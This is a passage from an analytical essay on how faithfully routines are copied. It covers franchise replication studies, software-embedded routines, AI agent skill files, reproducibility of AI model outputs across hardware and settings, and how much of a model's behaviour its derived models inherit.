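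In the same data, outlets missing at least one required product sold about 5.5 percent less on average. That gap may be little more than the missing product's own sales, rather than a penalty for deviating. If the 12 recommended shares add up to 100 percent, the ten products between the first and the last average about 6 percent of revenue each, so a shop that dropped one of them would lose roughly that much even if its other sales stayed the same. Causation could also run the other way, since owners are more likely to drop a product that has stopped selling.

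Survival also doesn't show how well an outlet did. If changes make results more variable, as the simulations of imperfect copying suggest, a count of closures will include the failures but won't distinguish an outlet that doubled its profits from one that barely survived.

### A plan with 335 steps

Szulanski and Jensen also studied copying on a larger scale, when Mail Boxes Etc. expanded into new countries. In each country, the company sold a master licensee the right to build a network of franchises and provided a 52-week plan with 335 steps. Franchisors usually watch individual shops closely but give master licensees much more freedom, according to *When innovation hurts*, an article in Brigham Young University's BYU News.

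*Presumptive adaptation and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer* (Szulanski and Jensen, 2006) is about presumptive adaptation, which means changing a practice so early or so much that the original can no longer help to diagnose problems. A licensee who follows the plan closely but recruits few franchisees can compare each step with what happened in the United States and look for the one that went differently. A licensee who has rewritten half of the plan can't do this, because the fault could lie in the plan, the changes or the way they combine. Szulanski and Jensen found that presumptive adaptation stalled network growth, while the networks of licensees who stayed close to the original practice grew remarkably fast.

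Szulanski and Jensen followed this up with data on 23 countries over several years. *Growing through copying* (2008) reports that networks grew more when the licensee had copied the plan more exactly, and that the benefit of copying in the first year lasted for several years. According to BYU News, a licensee who followed 10 percent more of the plan, or about 33 more steps, ended up with 20 more stores over eight years, and one who completed the whole plan gained 163 more stores than the average licensee, who followed about half of it.

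These two figures don't scale in proportion. Going from half of the plan to all of it means adding 10 percent five times, which at 20 stores each time makes 100 stores, not 163. They can be reconciled if each further 10 percent adds about a quarter more stores than the one before:

20 + 25 + 31 + 39 + 49 = 164

This pattern could arise because the steps depend on one another, so that each is worth more when the others are in place, or the two figures may come from different calculations. The larger figure is also less certain, because if the 23 licensees completed about half the plan on average, probably few came close to completing all of it. The markets also differ in size, and 163 stores is a lot for a small country, so the average is a poor forecast for any one market.

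The low average also limits what the study can show about exact copying. These licensees left out about 170 steps on average, whereas Intel's engineers argued over details as small as the bends in a pipe. The study mostly compares loose copies with somewhat closer ones. It gives a licensee who follows half of the plan a reason to follow more of it, but it is weak evidence about whether the last ten steps are worth following.

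### Austria and Canada

The master licensee for Austria thought the country was too different from the United States for the plan to work unchanged, so he recruited more educated and sophisticated franchisees, who could innovate in their own shops. They expected a higher return on their money, and the changed business didn't provide it. Fewer people were then willing to buy a franchise, and the network grew more slowly.

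This shows how one change can cause others. The licensee recruited a different kind of person, which changed the profit each shop had to make, which in turn reduced the number of possible buyers. He could probably have predicted the first effect, but the others depended on parts of the plan that he may not have connected with recruitment.

The Canadian licensee also believed that the American model was not ideal for his country, but he copied it exactly. After four years he felt he understood why it worked and could adapt it without destroying what made it succeed. The Canadian network became the second largest in the company.

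Other differences between Canada and Austria may explain part of the contrast. Canada has a larger population, and its language and business habits are closer to those of the United States, so an American plan should need fewer changes there. Jensen also chose these two cases to illustrate the result, and the other 21 countries may include a faithful licensee who did badly or an early innovator who did well.

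### Were the faithful licensees simply better?

The network data avoid the problem of reverse causation that applies to the outlet study, because a network's growth in its fifth year can't have caused its licensee to follow the plan in the first year. But something else could have caused both. A licensee with plenty of money and a capable staff can get through more of a 335-step plan in a year, and would probably open more stores under any plan. Hostile regulators or a shortage of good sites may make a licensee both skip steps and grow slowly.

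Some of the plan's steps may also be part of growing. The plan was a guide to building a network, so it presumably included finding sites and signing up franchisees. A licensee who completed those steps had already begun to expand, so we would expect the network to be larger a few years later. A better test would compare equally active licensees, some who worked on the plan's steps and others who worked on steps of their own.

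After eight years the advantage of close copying faded, and catering to local markets became more important. Jensen interprets this to mean that licensees have to understand the business before they can usefully change it. That is plausible, but a faithful licensee who grew quickly would also run out of good locations sooner, which would slow growth regardless of learning. A licensee's first-year choices should also matter less as time passes.

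The two sets of studies are not fully independent either. Szulanski and Jensen worked on both, and Winter and Szulanski had proposed the advice the studies support. The American chain in the outlet study rented out mailboxes, shipped parcels and made photocopies, which sounds a lot like Mail Boxes Etc. If it was the same company, nearly all of this evidence for exact copying comes from one business, whose plan may have been unusually good.

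### IKEA keeps changing its formula

IKEA, the Swedish furniture chain, has grown successfully without first settling on a fixed formula. Anna Jonsson and Nicolai Foss studied IKEA and concluded that it explores and copies at the same time, whereas Winter and Szulanski describe these as two successive phases. *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Foss 2009) explains that IKEA has internal units dedicated to sharing knowledge between stores, and that its corporate values encourage employees to question proven solutions. On this account, the Arrow core changes as the firm expands.

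IKEA still copies a great deal. Friesl, Larty and Jacobs, in *Putting strategy into action*, cite Jonsson and Foss's finding that it uses detailed descriptions of its store designs and personnel practices to keep its stores similar. But store managers can influence the formula through formal feedback, so a good idea from one store can become part of what the others copy. The Austrian licensee, by contrast, changed his own network without changing the company's plan.

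The outlet and network studies are evidence against changes that one outlet or one country makes alone. They aren't evidence against testing a change and then introducing it across the whole chain, because the American chain kept its required products essentially the same throughout the study. IKEA's success doesn't prove that constant revision is better, because IKEA is a single firm, chosen partly for its success, and nobody knows how it would have done with a fixed formula.

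D'Adderio (2014), in *The Replication Dilemma Unravelled*, also treats copying and change as goals an organisation can pursue together within one transfer. Intel did something similar by allowing one factory to try a new approach while the others stayed matched. A chain could let a few outlets experiment and keep the rest unchanged for comparison.

### Getting a good idea back to headquarters

Changes that harm outlets on average can still benefit the chain. Suppose 100 outlets each try something new for a year and lose 5.5 percent of their sales. Their combined loss equals a year's sales at 5.5 outlets. If one of the 100 ideas works and raises sales by 1 percent at all 2,444 outlets, the chain gains the equivalent of about 24 outlets' sales every year. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why headquarters and franchisees can reasonably disagree about experiments. The franchisee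 bears the cost of a failure, while most of the benefit of a success goes to others.

The chain gains nothing, however, if the idea stays in the outlet where it began. In *The Exploration Phase of Replication Strategies*, Friesl and Larty studied how ideas passed from franchisees to headquarters in a British franchise they call Alpha, which had more than 50 outlets selling marketing products and services to other businesses. Franchisees could raise ideas in regular meetings with the managing director or in sessions at the quarterly meetings. Friesl and Larty interviewed 20 franchisees and several people at headquarters, and focused on a few ideas that the managing director had turned down but franchisees kept pursuing.

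The franchisees tried to win headquarters over by probing for support, reframing their ideas or applying pressure. This could get an idea accepted, but by then the franchisees had often spent their own time and money on it and expected compensation. Disputes over who should pay then made it harder to introduce the idea across the chain. When franchisees paid for the work themselves, they tended to share the results directly with one another, which left groups of outlets doing things differently from the rest.

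Some outlets drift from the template because their owners tried to improve it and headquarters didn't listen. The managing director may still have been right to refuse. An idea is worth spreading only if it beats the existing practice and would work elsewhere, and success in one outlet is poor evidence of that. A new service may sell well in one town because of a nearby university or an unusually persuasive owner. Szulanski's causal ambiguity therefore makes it hard to transfer practices from outlets to headquarters, as well as from headquarters to outlets. Alpha is also only one company, and Friesl and Larty deliberately looked for cases where the formal route had failed.

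Alpha's manuals had mixed effects too. Friesl and colleagues examined how franchisees used 15 documents and other tools for sales and marketing, including ten steps to sales success that the firm called its Ten Commandments. These materials sometimes helped franchisees focus on the right tasks and coordinate them, but at other times franchisees departed from what the manuals prescribed. A chain that counts how many outlets have the manual will therefore learn little about how many follow it.

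### When to start adapting

The evidence for close copying is strongest when a newcomer takes over a business that already works in many places. The American chain began in 1980 and refined its routines for several years before settling them in the second half of the decade. Its required products had contributed to outlets' results in a wide range of locations. A chain with one successful shop has no such record, and an owner who copies that shop exactly may be copying its mistakes.

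New owners also know the least about what to change. *Scaling Rapidly While Maintaining Adherence to Operational Routines* (2022), an earlier draft of the study of required products, argues that inexperienced outlets tend to underestimate how valuable and complex the chain's knowledge is and to overrate their ability to improve on it. This fits the Canadian licensee's decision to wait, although he waited four years and the advantage of copying lasted about eight. None of these studies compares licensees who began to adapt after two, four and eight years, so the right time to start is unknown. It probably depends more on whether the owner can predict what a change will do than on how long they have been in business.

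Copying first also gives the owner something to compare changes with. A licensee with ten faithful shops can try a new service in two of them and see whether they outperform the other eight. If all ten differ from the start, the results will be much harder to interpret. This is a reason to make changes gradually and keep some outlets as they were, which is close to what Szulanski and Jensen mean by a conservative approach to adaptation.

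A chain can also require some practices and leave others optional, as the American chain did. Every outlet had to follow the required routines, while owners could adopt the optional ones if they suited the location. The finding about lower sales concerns only the required routines. An owner who rejected an optional service was still following the chain's rules, and may have been right to reject it. Deciding which practices to require is hard, and headquarters will sometimes get it wrong for the same reason that owners do.

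Close copying is least useful when customers' needs are changing. The data on American outlets end in 2000 or 2001, when the chain's business included photocopying, printing and office supplies for people who worked at home. Many of those people have since bought their own printers or stopped using paper for much of their work. An outlet that copied the 1990s product mix exactly would now sell things that fewer people need, and its owner might well notice this before headquarters did.

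## What happens when a routine is written into software?

Staff can't ignore the software they work with as easily as they can ignore a manual. If a chain builds a routine into a system that every outlet uses, it can change the routine everywhere by changing the program. Each copy of the program is exact, but the people using it still supply the tacit knowledge it lacks. Software therefore falls between a routine that only people carry and an AI model stored in a file.

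In 2002 the American pharmacy chain CVS was losing too many customers and set up a team to find out why. *Scale without Mass* (Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues, 2007) describes what the team found. About an hour before a customer was due to collect a prescription, a computer system checked that the drug was safe and then checked the customer's insurance. The insurance check ran into problems with 17 percent of prescriptions, and staff usually couldn't solve them because the customer wasn't there. Most of the causes were simple, such as a wrong date of birth or a change of employer.

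The team moved the insurance check to the start of the process, when the customer dropped off the prescription. CVS built the new order into its pharmacy system, and within a year more than 4,000 pharmacies were using it. More customers stayed, and customer satisfaction rose.

Pharmacists didn't have to remember the new order of the checks or agree with it, because the system now ran them that way. The change suited software unusually well because a computer already did both checks and asking a customer for a date of birth takes little skill. Software could not have copied how a good pharmacist tells an angry customer that the insurer won't pay.

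### Two firms in many cities

Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues asked what happens to an industry when its firms can copy their best practices more accurately. In their model, two firms each have a branch in every city, and the branch with the lower costs wins all of that city's customers. The firms keep finding better methods, which their branches copy with varying accuracy.

Suppose one firm's best method costs $1 less per customer than the other's. If the branches copy perfectly, that firm is cheaper everywhere and wins every city. If copying errors can shift the gap in any city by up to $4 either way, with every shift equally likely, the firm wins only five cities in eight. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With the errors it is

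(5/8)² + (3/8)² ≈ 0.53

and with perfect copying it is 1. Better copying therefore helps the better firm take over the market.

The model also predicts that the lead will change hands more often:

chance of a new leader = 1/2 − (a × k) / (4 × g)

Here k is the size of the copying errors, g is the largest possible gap between the two firms' best costs, and a, between 0 and 1, is how far the errors tend to favour the current leader. If k is 4, g is 5 and a is 0.5, the chance is 40 percent in each period. With perfect copying, k is 0 and the chance rises to 50 percent.

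This second prediction depends heavily on how the model represents the leader's advantage. In the model, that advantage comes entirely from copying errors, so it disappears when the errors do. A real leader may also have a better-known brand, which more accurate copying would not take away.

### Did industries change as predicted?

To test the predictions, Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues compared 61 American industries from 1987 to 2004. They measured each industry's use of information technology (IT) by the share of its physical capital that was computer hardware and software. They measured turnover by how many places firms moved each year when ranked by sales. Turnover was higher in industries that used more IT, and the difference grew after 1996, when the internet and systems like the one at CVS were spreading.

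The evidence on concentration is weaker. Over the whole period, industries that used more IT did not concentrate faster than the others. After 1996 they did, but only in estimates that gave more weight to industries with more employees. Without that weighting, the difference was not statistically significant. The study also can't rule out that faster-changing industries bought more computers.

The brokers Charles Schwab and Merrill Lynch show how quickly a lead can pass from one firm to another. Schwab offered all its customers online trades for $29.95 in January 1998, and by December its market value exceeded that of Merrill, which had nearly three times the client assets. Merrill introduced a similar service in June 1999, and by October 2005 its market value was almost four times Schwab's. Investors' enthusiasm for internet companies in 1998 probably explains part of Schwab's rise.

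A rival can buy similar software and still fail to copy the routine. In 2000 the retailer Kmart announced a $1.7 billion programme to adopt many of Wal-Mart's processes, including new computer systems. A year later it wrote off $130 million of the investment, and in January 2002 it declared bankruptcy. Kmart was already struggling, so its failure doesn't show how hard the processes were to imitate. But at least 80 percent of the cost of such a project goes on training and on the firm's own business practices, which the firm can't buy from a software company.

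### Growth by opening in more places

Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg (2023), in *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, used American census records on 445 industries from 1977 to 2013 to study how leading firms grew. These firms grew mainly by opening more sites, while their average site shrank. If the average site had stayed the same size, the largest firms would have added about 50% more jobs than they did.

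The Cheesecake Factory grew from 61 restaurants in 2003 to 214 in 2018, while the average number of employees per restaurant fell from 233 to 178. It uses technology to work out how many staff and how much food each restaurant needs each day, but it still teaches new dishes in person. Kitchen managers learn them at a central kitchen in California and then train their own cooks, and the dishes reach every menu within seven weeks.

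Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg argue that new technology lets a firm pay a large fixed cost once and then run every site more cheaply. For example, a hypothetical system that costs $10 million a year and saves each restaurant $100,000 would lose money for a chain of 61 restaurants but make money for a chain of 214. In practice, the Cheesecake Factory's headquarters staff grew from 140 to 450. Across industries, firms that spread to more places also tended to employ more people in headquarters and research.

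Other economists think large firms' growing national share is a sign of market power, perhaps protected by barriers to entry or friendly regulators. They point to rising profits and mark-ups, the amounts by which prices exceed costs. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg reply that local markets became less concentrated as the leading firms moved in, especially in small cities. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter also found that local concentration fell when a top firm opened a site and stayed lower for at least seven years. Jobs and sales grew fastest in the industries whose firms spread most, whereas firms that use market power usually restrict output.

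This is good evidence against local monopoly, but it doesn't rule out rising market power. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg had no data on mark-ups and treated them as constant in their model. A chain could take customers from local shops, cut its costs and keep most of the savings as profit. Their main results are also based on counts of sites and jobs rather than measures of software, so they can't show that software caused the expansion.

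In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues tested that link more directly with census data on about 5,000 firms. Firms that invested more in IT increased their sales, though the effects on employment were smaller and less certain. Their markets also became more concentrated. Larger firms gained more because IT helped them copy their operations across sites. The statistical evidence suggests that the investment caused these changes.

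### One template, 25 factories

CVS could change 4,000 pharmacies in a year because they all already used the same system. Installing a shared system can take much longer. *Managing Reverse Knowledge Flows in Routine Replication Programs* (Kandora, 2018) follows a multinational consumer goods maker that spent seven years, from 2009 to 2015, putting one software template into 25 factories and five regional offices. The company had grown by buying competitors, so its factories used many different systems. The template covered most of the factories' work, including purchasing, production planning, warehousing and accounts.

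Before each installation, a project team listed where the template differed from the factory's existing routines. The software staff wanted to install the template unchanged, and the factory staff usually defended their own methods. When the two groups took a dispute to senior managers, they often got only vague hints. In the end, the two groups often agreed to adjust the software to fit the factory's most important routines and use the template for the rest.

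A Polish factory accepted the template without much trouble. Two German factories kept their own routines for purchasing, collecting data on the shop floor and shipping goods, and the changes to the software delayed their project by almost a year. The company then added those changes to the template. Factories that already had the template also kept asking for improvements, so later factories received a different version. The earlier factories' versions became outdated unless someone paid to update them.

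The template was also incomplete at first, so the company's effort to replace local know-how with software depended on the know-how of its installers. A few consultants who knew one another kept the early installations consistent by talking. That became harder in 2011, when the company started on five more factories and hired consultants who were new to the company.

Users can work around a system, although this gets harder as it takes over more of their work. Consultants also had to stay at each factory for four to six weeks after the switch to help people use the software and correct mistakes. Kandora managed part of the programme, which gave him close access but also a reason to see it favourably. The study is mainly about how the company handled changes to the template, so it is hard to tell how similar the factories' daily work became.

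### Learning from the best agents

Programmers can build a routine into ordinary software only if somebody can describe it. An AI model trained on records of good work may pick up habits that the workers could not explain. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an AI assistant that made suggestions to customer-support agents during conversations. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet have it. Among 5,172 agents, access to the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15 percent on average.

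Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In the 2023 working paper, the gain was 34 percent for novices and low-skilled workers and 14 percent on average. The paper also gave suggestive evidence that the assistant was spreading the practices of more able workers.

The pattern fits this explanation, because the best agents would gain little from an assistant that had learned their own methods. It would also fit an assistant that merely saved novices from looking things up. Weak sellers also gained the most in the sales call centre that Sandvik and colleagues studied, but they had to ask a colleague for advice, while agents with the assistant could get help without asking anyone. The study of the assistant first appeared in draft in April 2023, so the assistant was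 much weaker than today's models.

### Written procedures for AI agents

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, can also use written procedures. *Learning by Doing* (2026) points out that every run starts from the same weights and instructions, so a successful run doesn't change the next one. Organisations may remember a routine by performing it, but an agent of this kind needs a record. One way to provide it is a skill, a folder containing written instructions and sometimes scripts or reference files. The agent sees each skill's name and description and opens the instructions if the skill seems relevant.

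*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks. Curated skills, which people had written or chosen for their expertise, raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. All 18 combinations improved, but results got worse on 13 tasks, sometimes because the skill prescribed a needlessly heavy method. Short and medium-length skills raised the pass rate by about 20 percentage points, while exhaustive ones raised it by less than one.

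The same skill file can help more in one agent program than in another. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 42 to 43 percent of tasks in each of two agent programs. Adding skills raised the pass rate by 18 percentage points in one program and 11 in the other.

These gains probably overstate what a typical skill does, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Many skills in everyday use may also be worse than the curated ones. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, 2026) found that over 99 percent of real skill files broke at least one recommended practice, although some of these faults may be harmless. Agents also have to choose to load the right file. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), Claude passed 55.4 percent of tasks when told to load the curated skills, but 51.2 percent when it could choose whether to.

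In *SkillsBench*, Li and colleagues tried three set-ups in which agents wrote their own skills without testing them. The agents did 8 to 12 points worse with these skills than with none. Some never found the files they had written, and others followed confidently worded instructions that were wrong. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), agents did better with self-written skills than with none, but not as well as with human-written ones.

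Models can match or beat people at writing skills when they test and revise what they write. In *SkillEvolver* (2026), skills that a model had revised once did better than human-curated ones on 24 of 83 tasks, equally well on 38 and worse on 21. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate method and reached a pass rate of 60.7 percent, compared with 56.4 percent for human-curated skills. But SkillEvolver's method reached only 54.5 percent in that test, so the ranking seems to depend on the model and the set-up. The comparison also favours the models somewhat, because they could practise on training tasks, while the human authors wrote their skills independently of the benchmark.

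Anyone can copy a skill file exactly, but a model that rewrites one tends to lose part of it. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models rewrite skill files written by experts 30 times. They told the models to find problems and improve the text, but gave them no way to test the result. The average pass rate on SkillsBench tasks fell by 7.1 points after the first rewrite and by 14.6 points after the thirtieth.

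To find out what the models were losing, Guo and colleagues asked each one to write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. They then split the expert's file into separate items, such as steps and commands. An item that appeared in all ten of the model's own skills had an 84 percent chance of surviving 30 rewrites, compared with 23 percent for an item that appeared in none. Restoring the lost items that appeared in none of the model's own skills recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points.

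So the models mostly kept what they would have written anyway and dropped what only the expert had supplied. A franchisee who rewrites a chain's plan runs a similar risk, because the most valuable steps may be those a newcomer would never have thought of. Guo and colleagues got better results by leaving the expert's text unchanged and marking the items the model would not have written itself, which raised the pass rate by 4.8 points over the unmarked original.

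## How exact is a copy of an AI model?

Copying an AI model can mean duplicating the files that hold its weights, making a second installation behave like the first, or training a new model from an old one. Anyone with access to the files can duplicate them perfectly. Reproducing the behaviour is harder, and a model trained from another usually learns only part of what the original could do.

### Checking every bit

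A model with 70 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, fills about 140 gigabytes, or 1.1 trillion bits. To check a copy, engineers use a checksum, a short value calculated from the entire file. A common method called SHA-256 processes the file block by block, feeding each result into the next step, and produces a 256-bit checksum. Changing one bit anywhere in the file changes about half of those 256 bits. The recipient calculates the copy's checksum, compares it with the one the sender published, and downloads the file again if they differ. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible checksums, so a damaged file has practically no chance of matching by accident.

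A checksum covers every bit of a model, including those whose purpose nobody knows. The recipient can check a copy without access to the original, using only the original's 64-character checksum. No firm can inspect a routine this thoroughly. Intel's engineers, for example, could compare only what they thought to measure.

Copying a model's weights therefore copies its tacit knowledge, along with all its faults. Nobody can fully write down how a large model recognises sarcasm, any more than Polanyi's swimmers could explain how they stayed afloat. But every new swimmer has to learn the skill, whereas a new copy of the model has it as soon as the file arrives. Causal ambiguity doesn't prevent copying, because the person copying the file doesn't need to know which weights matter. Weights are thus much closer to information in Arrow's sense than a trained team is.

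A matching checksum shows only that two files are the same. For many purposes the test is too strict, since a copy with one weight wrong in its last digit will fail it but probably behave no differently. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee identical behavior, because models run from identical files can give different answers to the same question.

### The same weights, different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At higher temperatures, two copies will often answer the same question differently, as will one copy asked twice. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so identical copies should give identical answers.

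Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. They described the test in a September 2025 post on the company's research blog, *Connectionism*. Nowrin reports in course slides on the work, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, that the model produced 80 different answers and that the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical through the 102nd token and began to diverge at the 103rd.

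The differences begin with rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models use, can represent 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

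Such errors matter most when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one case that Yuan and colleagues traced, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run of the same question, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent for "know". Once two copies produce different words, their answers can differ widely, because each new word depends on the ones before it.

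But a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time. Horace He explains the variation by noting that servers process requests from many users in batches, and the software divides up its sums differently depending on the batch size. Willison (2025) quotes the post's conclusion that changing load is the main reason nearly all such services give inconsistent answers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

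Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems (2.5 percent). Some right answers presumably became wrong and some wrong ones right, so the total score may have barely changed.

He's team removed the variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the resulting slowdown at about 61.5 percent for the first version and about 34 percent after the team behind SGLang, a program for running models, improved it. Tests in *LLM-42* (2026) showed that a single request for repeatable output could cut a server's throughput by 56 percent, because every other request in the batch had to use the slower method too. *LLM-42* suggests that this may be why providers mostly kept the method for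 debugging and verification.

The slowdown from making output repeatable has since shrunk a lot. Xin and colleagues' method, once tuned for the expected traffic, took only 4 to 17 percent longer per token than ordinary serving. In vLLM, another program for running models, repeatable output is still off by default and needs fairly recent NVIDIA chips, according to the documentation page *Batch Invariance*. The guarantee also covers only one set-up at a time, so a second data centre's answers may still differ from the first one's if it has different chips or divides the model among a different number of them.

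### Different machines

Yuan and colleagues measured how much a model's score depends on the machines running it. They ran four small models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of chip, two or four chips at a time, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of one model's score across the 12 set-ups. That model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reasons at length before it answers. FP16 is another 16-bit format, and FP32 uses 32 bits, so it rounds much less.

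| Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| MATH-500 (500 problems) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points comes from a test with only 30 problems, and tossing a coin to decide whether each answer was right would produce about the same spread. On 500 problems, most of the variation averages out. So rounding seems to change which problems a copy gets right much more than how many. Models that didn't reason at length varied less, with standard deviations of under two points on the 30-problem test, probably because two copies have fewer chances to diverge in a short answer.

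The number format alone can also change an answer. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same model and prompt on the same hardware in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, and got different outputs. When the top tokens were nearly tied, they redid the last step of the calculation in 32 bits. On one type of chip, this raised the rate of exact matches by 22 to 36 percentage points, but it stopped helping once a batch contained eight or more requests.

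### Different settings and hosts

Settings can also change the average score. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that tends to get stuck in loops when it reasons, scored 19.6 percent on MATH-500 at temperature 1.0. An earlier study, whose published code used 0.6, had reported 7.9 percent. Most answers failed because the model ran out of tokens before finishing, which happened 80 percent of the time in the newer test and 93 percent in the earlier one. The score therefore mostly reflects how often the model stopped looping. With reasoning off, which is the default, the model finished all 256 of its answers to a few easy prompts.

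A company that downloads this model has the right weights but can still get less than half the score if it chooses the wrong temperature. The studies may also have differed in other ways, and a larger model is probably less sensitive to temperature.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, worried about this kind of difference among the firms that host Kimi K2, a model whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025 it published a test that sends the same requests to each host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. The test checks when the model uses a software tool and whether it formats the tool's inputs correctly. Some hosts' results were close to Moonshot's, but on others the model used tools much less often or made more formatting errors. A host might have compressed the weights to save memory, in which case it no longer has an exact copy, or it might have the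 right weights and a faulty prompt template. Moonshot could distinguish these cases with a checksum of the host's files, but not by comparing outputs.

A developer can have the same trouble with its own model. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of hardware, made by Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and in August 2025 users began to complain that answers had got worse. The company found three separate faults, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) relates:

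- The system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different length of input. This affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary, but 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- A wrong setting on servers that used Google's chips corrupted some of the text that three models produced in late August and early September.
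- A hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It disturbed the step that picks out the most probable tokens.

The routing fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic blamed infrastructure alone for all three faults, so by its account the weights were fine. Unlike rounding, these faults made the answers worse on average.

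In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software, complained again. This time the servers were working normally, and the faults were in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes. In March, the company lowered the program's default reasoning effort because long waits made it appear to freeze. Later that month, a bug made the program keep deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour, so the model continued without a record of why it had made its choices. In April, Anthropic added a line to the standing instructions that limited final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. This addition lowered scores on one coding evaluation by 3 percent.

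A checksum of the weights doesn't cover everything an AI agent relies on, as the deleted reasoning shows. The agent's instructions, its record of the work so far and its tools also affect what it does, which is probably why the same skill files helped Claude Opus 4.7 more in one agent program than in another.

### Children of a model

Companies often want a model that differs from the original. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a fairly small set of examples for a particular purpose. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. Merging combines the weights of several models, most simply by averaging them. In each case the new model has different weights and keeps only part of the behavior of its source models.

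Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied this using data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Many models are listed with the model they were made from, so the researchers could draw family trees. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 146 descendants over five generations. Only two of its 18 children have children of their own. A few lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

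Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, short labels that record things such as licence, languages and task. Models in the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, and the resemblance decreased with each generation between them. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

Random mutation would make siblings less alike than parent and child. About 85 percent of children had the same licence as their parent. If children changed independently and at random, both siblings would keep the parent's licence in only 72 percent of pairs (0.85²), and a few more pairs would match by coincidence. Siblings can be more alike than that only if children tend to change in the same direction.

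Licences tended to change in one direction. Laufer and colleagues found an ordering of the 20 most common licences that 84 percent of the changes followed, from restrictive commercial licences towards ones that allow almost any use or require only that derivatives stay open. Some developers had apparently dropped conditions that the parent's licence obliged them to keep. Derivative models also listed fewer languages than their parents, and increasingly only English. Their documentation was about half as long, and around 30 percent of them had documentation labelled as automatically generated. The stated task changed in 23 percent of cases.

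These traits are labels, and the study did not examine the models' weights. Changing a model's licence doesn't change how it works, and a model listed as English-only may still be able to produce French. Siblings may look alike partly because their developers used the same fine-tuning software, which fills in the same labels. The study is good evidence of how developers treat the models they adapt, but not of how much of a parent's ability survives.

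### Learning from a parent's output

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) examines what happens to ability when each model learns only from the previous model's output. In the simplest version, a model's knowledge is a list of items, each with a probability. A child model sees a sample of its parent's output, and its own probabilities are the frequencies in that sample. Biologists use the same mathematics to describe genetic drift, in which a small population loses rare variants by chance. If an item makes up one in 1,000 of the parent's outputs, a sample of 200 has an 82 percent chance of missing it. Once the child has missed it, no later generation can learn it from that lineage.

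Gilestro measures diversity, H, as the chance that two items drawn at random are different:

H = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Suppose someone draws two items from the child. With probability 1/n, both come from the same one of the n samples, so they must be identical. Otherwise they come from two separate draws from the parent, which differ with probability H. Expected diversity therefore falls by the factor (1 − 1/n) in each generation, and after t generations it is

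H₀ × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With 200 samples per generation, half of the diversity is gone after about 138 generations. With ten samples, it takes fewer than seven.

Adding fresh real data in each generation stops the decline. If each generation adds m real samples to n inherited ones, and m is much smaller than n, diversity settles at roughly 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data. The share of real samples in the training data makes almost no difference, so one real sample per generation preserves about two-thirds of the diversity and ten preserve about 95 percent, whether the child model learns from 200 samples or two million.

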